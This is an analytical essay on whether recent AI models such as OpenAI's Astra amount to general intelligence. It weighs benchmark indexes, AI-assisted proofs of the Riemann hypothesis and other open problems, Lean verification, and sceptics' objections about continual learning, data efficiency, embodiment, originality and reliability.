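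The two organisations used different tests, so these findings mostly don't contradict OpenAI's own results, although Live Science writes that they do. Astra can be much better than Sol at running a business application and worse at answering a bank's customers. But OpenAI chose which tests to feature in its launch post, and a reader who saw only those results would overestimate how evenly Astra had improved.

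Astra's ranking then rose with no change to the model, because Artificial Analysis revised its index. The day after publishing Astra's score of 61, it released version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private test sets, which are harder for companies to prepare for. By September 7 it had moved to version 4.3, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53. Astra's score fell because the tests were harder, but its move from five points behind Fable 5.1 to level with it shows how much a ranking depends on what goes into the average. By the end of September, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58.

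### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of academic knowledge, with 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers kept only those that the leading models of the time had failed. Each has a definite answer that a computer can mark. No individual would do well on the whole exam, because an expert on Roman inscriptions is unlikely to know much about the anatomy of hummingbirds. A model with a high score has broader academic knowledge than any person, but the exam doesn't test whether it can choose a worthwhile question or work on one for a month.

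Astra scored 57.2% with tools such as web search, according to the AGI Society. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a commentator's running list of signs of superintelligence, gives 74.2% with tools in an entry on Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That figure is second-hand, and the two companies may have allowed different tools. If the scores are comparable, Anthropic's model is 17 points ahead on a test of general knowledge. Fable 5.2 also leads OpenAI's newest model on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.

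### How one score can leap while the index creeps up

Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times its predecessor's score in the same harness, while the combined measures showed ordinary progress or none. Epoch's formula shows how both can be true. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a steep *a* of 0.75, a model at 155 on the index would score almost nothing. A model at 163, the previous high, would score about 18%, and one at 167, Astra's level, about 82%. That jump would look like a breakthrough, although underlying capability had risen by only four points. ARC-AGI-3 is probably steep in this way, partly because squaring the efficiency ratio keeps scores low until a model plays nearly as well as people.

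Averaging also hides a large gain on a single test. If the score on one of ten tests rises by 55 points and the others stay the same, the average rises by 5.5 points. Small losses on the other tests can cancel most of that increase.

Steepness may not explain the whole jump. If the rest came from practice on similar games, the index gives the better picture of Astra's general ability. But most benchmarks mainly reward knowledge and skills a model already has, so an index built from them could miss a real advance in learning. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing Astra and Sol on several new kinds of learning task that neither company nor model could have prepared for, such as an invented language or an unfamiliar laboratory instrument. If Astra had a large lead on all of them, it would be hard to attribute that lead to practice at games.

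## Do AI proofs of open mathematical problems show general intelligence?

Brockman gave solved mathematical problems as one reason for his claim about AGI, and that argument has grown stronger since the launch. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. But Astra produced neither that proof nor most of the autumn's other celebrated results. These results therefore support Brockman's remark that people will date AGI to "about this time" more than his remark that "it might be about this model".

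| Result | System | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6%, on problems with known answers |
| Epoch AI's set of open Erdős problems | Astra | 2 of 68 solved within a fixed budget |
| Bound of 186 on small prime gaps | Astra, which "helped" | Proof published by OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Claimed in September, no Clay prize |
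| 722 manuscripts | Unreleased OpenAI model | 3 withdrawn, many others not yet reviewed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with an internal version of Claude | Checked by computer, not yet fully understood |

### What Astra itself has done

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. Astra scored 97.6% on it, according to OpenAI's launch post, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, a high score shows that a model can solve very hard problems, but not that it can discover something mathematicians don't know.

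Open problems are a better test of discovery. In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting questions left by Paul Erdős and put a couple of hundred on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could resolve the more obscure ones. Epoch's test uses 68 Erdős problems that no one had solved. Within the fixed budget, Astra solved two and failed on the other 66. The result is especially useful because it includes the failures, which a company's list of solved problems usually leaves out.

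OpenAI also credited Astra with two results about prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by themselves and 1. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but some still come close together. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Mathematicians have long conjectured that the true figure is 2. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed for more than 80 years.

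Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that OpenAI credited Astra with solving or making "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields from group theory to cryptography. If these results hold up, they are achievements few people could match. But OpenAI said Astra "helped" with the prime-gap proof, which leaves it unclear how much of the proof was Astra's.

### OpenAI's unreleased model

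The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous question about them is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on breakdown in fluid equations.

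A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the 2023 paper on "sparks" of AGI and now worked at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

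Understanding AI describes the September result as the solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. That description may be right, because the institute's official wording allows an outside force in a proof of breakdown. But the institute has not awarded a prize for the result.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that they came from a single internal model, presumably the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and it used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The manuscripts fall into 372 families. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

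OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had computer-checked proofs. It had warned that some results might contain errors and that readers should treat the collection as raw research output, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. The strongest result was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had proved it would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

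### What the Riemann hypothesis says

About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million are, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that for the first trillion numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula stays very accurate however large the numbers get.

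Lowell Schoenfeld made this precise in 1976. He showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error in counting the primes up to any number *x* of at least 2,657 is less than

√x · ln x / (8π)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is well inside it. A computer can check cases like this one at a time, but only a proof covers them all.

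Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a "real" and an "imaginary" part) and returns another. He proposed that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. Each zero of the second kind adds a small wobble to the count of primes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would allow larger wobbles, and the formula's error could then exceed Schoenfeld's limit.

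### What a Lean proof certifies

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the steps before it and from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel follows exact rules, whereas AI models are statistical. If Claude invented a convincing but invalid argument, the kernel should reject it.

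People still have to rule out three problems that the kernel doesn't catch by itself, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. The code might add an axiom that assumes what it claims to prove. It might contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished step through. Or the theorem in the code might differ from the famous problem. For example, it might cover only zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are none, so the kernel would accept a theorem that is true and easy to prove but worthless.

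A computer can list the axioms a proof uses and find any placeholders left in it, but a mathematician has to read the theorem to check that it states the intended problem. Other people had already done most of that work here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved that existing statement, so they could not choose an easier one.

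OpenAI's claim about matrix multiplication, published on November 24, shows why the wording matters. The usual method of multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ operations, and researchers have been lowering that exponent since 1969. OpenAI claimed that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. But *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers only calculations without division, while the paper's claim allows division. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong if they concern the same kind of calculation.

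### Who has checked the Riemann proof?

The day after Alpöge's announcement, two organisations that support Lean and its library certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checks used several independent programs, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

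Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files himself. He confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). One checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes, and another took about 28.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, which suggests that much of the original length was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version the next day and found no errors. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument, while the rest built the mathematics that argument needed.

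The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong, but perhaps no one understands it yet. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. By December 1, other people had produced explanations of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with extensive help from AI, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that there had been no complete independent human review. Kontorovich told the Associated Press that the proof would very likely satisfy him because it had passed the computer check, but that he still had to "do the work" (reposted as HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

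The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance" but said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Unless the institute changes the rules, it is very unlikely to award the prize before the end of 2028, but this delay isn't evidence against the proof.

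### How much of the proof was Claude's?

In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had an idea for combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards the right version of the main problem. Claude then supplied the steps that he thought would most astonish other mathematicians. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. The work took about six weeks.

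Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The Riemann proof is evidence of how hard a problem an expert and an AI can now solve together, but it is hard to use as evidence about Claude alone. Alpöge had been thinking about the problem since he was a student, and most people who typed "prove the Riemann hypothesis" into the same model would probably have got nowhere. The October manuscripts are better evidence of what an AI can do without expert guidance, because most came from a single prompt.

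A person may also have been close to a proof without AI. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of about 900 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, considered it credible, though Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If it is correct, one person could solve the problem without AI, and the AI's advantage was mainly speed.

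### Musk and the mathematicians

On November 22, Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by saying that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming the world to the "Singularity" (NDTV, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still couldn't learn to drive the way a teenager does. Musk's claim is much stronger than Brockman's because superintelligence is a far higher standard than AGI. The evidence Musk cited comes from one field, and an expert mathematician directed the project that produced it.

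Three days after Musk's post, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that the week felt much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026). But he hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematics. He was reacting both to the Riemann proof and to separate proofs, just published by OpenAI and Anthropic, that VP differs from VNP. That problem dates from 1979 and concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version had passed three outside checkers but that there was no public evidence of a full review by mathematicians.

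According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson now assumes a proof from these companies is correct unless he hears otherwise, because they publish Lean proofs to back their claims. He also wrote that he was "virtually certain" they were withholding results that would break some encryption now in use. He had not seen those results, and nobody else has confirmed them, so they are not yet evidence for AGI.

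Other mathematicians cared less about whether the proof was correct than about what people could learn from it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medallist, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Neither reaction implies that the AI lacks intelligence, since a person can also solve a problem and explain the solution badly.

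### The case for inferring general intelligence

Open problems are much stronger evidence than exams or puzzles, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. A model can still borrow methods from the literature, and the Riemann proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem. But mathematicians also work this way, and adapting old ideas to new settings is a large part of their job.

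Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, said in March that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. As late as October, he guessed that a proof with AI might come in 2050. If he was right that the problem needed new mathematics or a new link, Alpöge and Claude must have found one. It may take months to find out, because mathematicians can't judge how original the ideas are until they understand them.

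Long proofs also require abilities that are useful elsewhere. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quotes, listed some things that made mathematical research hard for AI: long-term planning, consistency, handling a lot of context, unclear rewards and a shortage of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If models have overcome all of them in mathematics, we should expect progress in law, engineering and management too.

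### The case against

Lean may have let the companies get around one of Litt's obstacles, unclear rewards, without overcoming it. In most jobs, it can take a manager months to learn whether a decision was good. In formal mathematics, Lean can check a proof within minutes, so developers can have a model attempt millions of proofs and train it on the ones that succeed. Few other fields allow this, apart from some kinds of programming and games with clear rules.

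Automatic checking also makes search much more effective. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and the checker will find the correct proof among the failures. Now suppose the model has a 1% chance of writing an excellent plan for merging two hospitals. It would write about five such plans in 500 attempts, but someone would have to read all 500, and might well choose the wrong one. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, yet it would look brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at management.

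This explanation probably doesn't account for everything. OpenAI released some of the October manuscripts without Lean proofs and has withdrawn only three, so its model may be fairly good at judging ordinary written arguments. But few people have had time to read them, so more errors may turn up. A model could also have learned to judge arguments by training on problems with automatic checks.

Anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis alone would certainly be intelligent in a general sense, but we can't assume the same of a machine. Chollet's point about chess applies here too, since a machine may reach the same result by another route. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the AI proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but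 would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison goes too far, because the proof does contain mathematical ideas that people are now studying. But it does illustrate that the proof alone doesn't show how well the machine would do at other tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, took a position between the two. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He found the result alarming because this could include improving AI itself. If he is right, AI could change the world a great deal while remaining poor at work that is hard to test.

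### Fields without automatic checking

Astra's scores are a small test of whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. OpenAI reported that scores rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 (83.0% to 97.6%) and on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer (22.4% to 64.6%). They rose much less on LifeSciBench, a life-science test (59.9% to 60.3%), and on OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry (47.4% to 49.3%). We would expect roughly this pattern if progress were fastest where software can check the work. However, the tests differ in difficulty, so a ten-point gain may be much harder on one than on another.

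Fiction is even harder for a computer to verify, and no program can identify which of a model's stories are good during training. In a newsletter published the week after the Riemann announcement, Mowshowitz said AI systems were still "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, had asked models to write a scene from an obscure detective novel, given the events leading up to it. She thought Astra was easily the best at the task, but that getting any model to write good prose was very hard. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, considered Google's new Gemini Neon "great at writing". Piper and Hendrycks may each be right about the model they were discussing, but no program can check their judgments.

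Parts of mathematics also lack automatic checks, including choosing a question and judging which results matter. OpenAI's matrix paper contained a new lower limit on the size of the circuits needed to tell whether a list contains duplicates, which may be the first major advance in its area since the early 1970s. The limit appeared only as a step towards the main result. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, and specialists have yet to verify it. A mathematician who had knowingly proved such a result would have put it in the title. The AI may have recognised the result's importance and not been asked to point it out, but nothing in the paper suggests that it recognised this.

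Better evidence would come from giving the models that produced these proofs work that can be assessed only by human judgment or later events. For example, a model might have to use a school's records and interviews with parents to find out why pupils keep leaving and recommend a remedy, or write a history from an archive that no historian has used. Experts would compare the results with those of experienced people without knowing which were which, and the testers would report every attempt. If the models did as well as the professionals across many such tasks, it would be hard to attribute their success in mathematics mainly to automatic checking. If they did much worse, the proofs would look like the strongest results of systems with very uneven abilities.

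Laboratory science would be a useful intermediate case. An experiment shows whether an idea works, but it may take a month and cost thousands of dollars, so a model can't try 500 ideas and keep the best. It would have to choose a few promising ones, as a scientist does.

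## What do sceptics say is missing, and what do defenders reply?

When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun replied that AI still couldn't learn to drive the way a teenager does. Other sceptics point to gaps in memory, originality and reliability. Many of the replies come from people who think AGI arrived before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the language models of the time already had general intelligence.

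### Learning after training

Developers adjust a model's weights during training and then freeze them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that they can't simply keep training the model because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first saw it in small models more than 35 years ago. People forget too, but usually gradually. Part of the reason may be that the brain stores new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another, the neocortex, changes slowly.

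A model with frozen weights can still keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both kinds of learning with one formula, which in simplified notation is

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, *s* is whatever the system has saved outside them, *e* is new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes. If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ and only the saved material changes. So each time the model works, it has to reread the relevant parts of that material in its context, the text it is processing.

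Suppose a bakery puts an AI in charge of its kitchen. A note that the second oven runs ten degrees hot will be as useful next month as today. An apprentice learns over a few hundred batches how dough looks when it is ready, but that is much harder to write down.

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called AI models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later agreed. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

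Patel has also set out the case for not worrying about whether models can learn on the job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he notes that new employees often take six months to become useful, and asks what would happen if a model's context could hold those six months. A model that could consult everything that had happened at work might never need to change its weights.

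Some evidence supports this. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a series of related tasks, such as fixing faults in the same database. It solved 28.8% of them when it started afresh each time and 49.4% when it could see its earlier attempts. Updating some of its weights as well raised this to 51.6%, so about nine tenths of the total gain came from context. But with context alone, the model often skipped checks on the current task, and the weight updates helped to restore them.

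Larger models have trouble using their experience too. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they relied too heavily on recent observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Keeping the whole conversation worked better than specialised memory software.

The *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 with frozen weights, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These low figures don't show how much the agent learned. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete all five in about 24% of tasks. Opus 5's results are therefore close to those of a fairly capable agent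 that gets neither better nor worse as it goes along.

None of these experiments resembles six months in a job, so they can't show whether notes would be enough in one. Companies also have a reason to keep weights frozen even if they learn to update them safely. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model partly because "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

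### Learning from little data

LeCun's reply to Musk was partly about how much practice a machine needs. NDTV quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk has "billions of hours of training data" and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. Joscha Bach makes a similar complaint about language models, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, gives the example of its author's four-month-old child, who will learn to speak without first needing huge amounts of text from Wikipedia.

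Someone answered LeCun that "Technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training." This is a good reply, because at 16 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has spent about 99,000 hours judging distances and guessing what other people will do next. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times the 20 hours of lessons, but only about 10,000 times the teenager's waking hours.

The remaining gap depends on whose figures we use. According to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, the driverless-taxi company Waymo has logged millions of hours. Five million hours would be about 50 times the teenager's waking life. We can't tell from either figure how little data a machine would need, since a company that can easily collect more usually will.

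Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a year. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large for this analogy. She thinks a baby recognises patterns, while a model learns through the sheer amount of data. A simpler problem is that the analogy ignores the ability to learn, which is what Chollet wants to measure. If both masters took up a new game, we would expect the one who learned chess in a year to pull ahead.

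Dwarkesh Patel describes a reply from defenders that deals with this better. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a conversation. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view, because with OpenAI's memory features it usually needed fewer moves than the median person. Bach's objection then applies mostly to how developers made the model, though it still matters for subjects with little data, such as a language with 300 speakers.

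### Physical skill

LeCun also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Automated driving is further along, and another reply to him claimed that "superhuman" driverless cars already carry customers. Waymo does sell rides in cars with no driver in several American cities, but the reply gave no evidence that the cars were superhuman. LeCun was talking about level 5, which El Cronista (2026) defines as driving without human intervention in all conditions. Waymo's taxis don't meet that standard because they operate only in areas the company has chosen, so LeCun was right too. Level 5 is a strict standard, though, since many licensed drivers also avoid driving in some conditions, such as snow.

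Driverless taxis are weak evidence that Astra is AGI, because they are built only to drive, which makes them no more general than a machine that only plays chess.

Patel's explanation for slow progress in using ordinary software may apply even more strongly to robots. He argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. Developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, at some expense, but a kitchen simulation that accurately models things like breaking eggs is presumably harder to build.

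Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires a body. They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Their comment in Nature begins with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, counts controlling a body among those tasks, and points out that the alien could therefore be intelligent without meeting the definition.

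Will Conner thought the comparison with Hawking was unfair, because Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. He also suggested a better reason to care about bodies, since a general intelligence may have to respond to feedback from its surroundings. But a software agent also gets feedback, for example when a program it has written crashes. Conner's argument therefore makes interaction necessary, which is possible without a body.

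### Originality

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He has wanted AGI to succeed for decades, so he has little reason to understate what Astra can do. However, someone who uses a model for his own work will mostly ask it for things he already knows how to do.

The autumn's mathematical proofs, and similar results in other fields, seem to answer Goertzel directly, but he was describing Astra and could still be right about it even if he was wrong about later models. Unreleased models produced the most famous mathematical proofs. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model also proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by the third day.

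*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to the comment in Nature, gives two reasons not to be impressed when AI solves an open problem. Following Terence Tao, they say that the successes with Erdős problems came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. They also say that some of these problems stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second reason doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have worked on. The first might, but mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well enough to tell.

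Some sceptics say that models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, and never extrapolate beyond them. If a shop has sold ice cream on days between 15 and 30 degrees, predicting its sales at 22 degrees is interpolation and predicting them at 38 is extrapolation. In the replies to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor accepted the sceptics' claim but thought that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another doubted that the distinction helps with large models. With thousands of variables instead of one, almost every new case lies outside the old ones in some respect, so almost everything a model does would count as extrapolation.

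The argument in the Nature comment also implies that the demand for originality is unfair. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, the comment describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems, and the third is revolutionary discovery. The comment says that current models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third.

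That is a fair reply to anyone who demands great discoveries, but creativity can also be ordinary, as when a bored child makes up a game on a long car journey. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals as people do, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer well when someone asked. Whether such an oracle would be an AGI depends on the definition. Few tests address the factual question of whether a model with no instructions would find anything worth doing.

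### Reliability

Gary Marcus and his co-authors think current models are too unreliable to be generally intelligent, and that good benchmark scores can hide this. They describe an experiment in which people and models judged how much to trust news sources. Their final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave confident answers.

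Chen and colleagues reply that models make things up less often than they used to, and that people also have false memories which they assert with confidence. On Daily Nous, Freschi answers that models and people make completely different kinds of mistake. Another contributor, nikolasdi, says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly what the limits of their knowledge are, and nikolasdi expects those warnings to match the professor's errors.

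This matters because workplaces design their checks to catch human mistakes. A hospital might have a second nurse confirm a dose, since tired people misread labels. It probably has no procedure for catching an AI system that calculates the dose correctly but reports an allergy the patient doesn't have.

Astra is better in this respect than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's factual test, Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 92% for Sol. Suppose each model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Sol would give 368 wrong answers and Astra 204, so about 38% of Sol's answers and 25% of Astra's would be wrong. That is progress on questions chosen to be hard, but a user still couldn't tell which of Astra's answers were wrong.

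### The case that AGI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares that year's chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation, and its successors did the same thing better.

They considered the chatbots general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages and "instructability". The last is the most important, because it lets a user describe a task that no engineer planned for. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model can attempt this from the description alone.

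The essay gives four reasons why people are reluctant to call current models AGI. They may distrust the tests, be committed to another theory of intelligence, believe that humans are special or fear the economic consequences. Only the first reason directly concerns the evidence, and the essay largely accepts it, because developers can train a model for a particular exam. The other three might explain why some people are biased, but that would not show that they are wrong.

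Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed the essay in a long line of failed predictions. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Old mistakes are a reason for caution but can't show that a new claim is wrong. The essay's standard is a more serious problem. The essay claims that models can competently do almost any information task that a person can do, state in words and score. This excludes skills such as a baker's judgement of dough. "Competently" was also generous for 2023, when models still made simple arithmetic mistakes, though it is easier to defend now.

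Agüera y Arcas restated his case after Astra's launch. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word of a story in which someone leaves ice cream on a dashboard in July requires some knowledge of sunshine and cars. Musser points out that human language is separate from other mental abilities, since people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that models have no such clean separation.

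His reply doesn't settle how much of the world is ever recorded in text. A contributor to Leiter Reports writes that law professors who have studied the models say the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The contributor thinks this is because models learn from written judgments, and judges don't write down all their reasons. If so, training models on more judgments won't make them decide cases much more like judges.

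The argument in Nature depends less on language. It rests on the assumption that individual humans have general intelligence. We recognise this intelligence in other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we don't expect anyone to be perfect or to master every field. Its conclusion is that, since current models perform as well as many people whom we call intelligent, we should call the models intelligent too.

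The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagines a table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin acknowledges this and says his point was conceptual.

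He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But a language model is tiny compared with his table, so it can't store a reply to everything and must work most of them out. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system needn't be so large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

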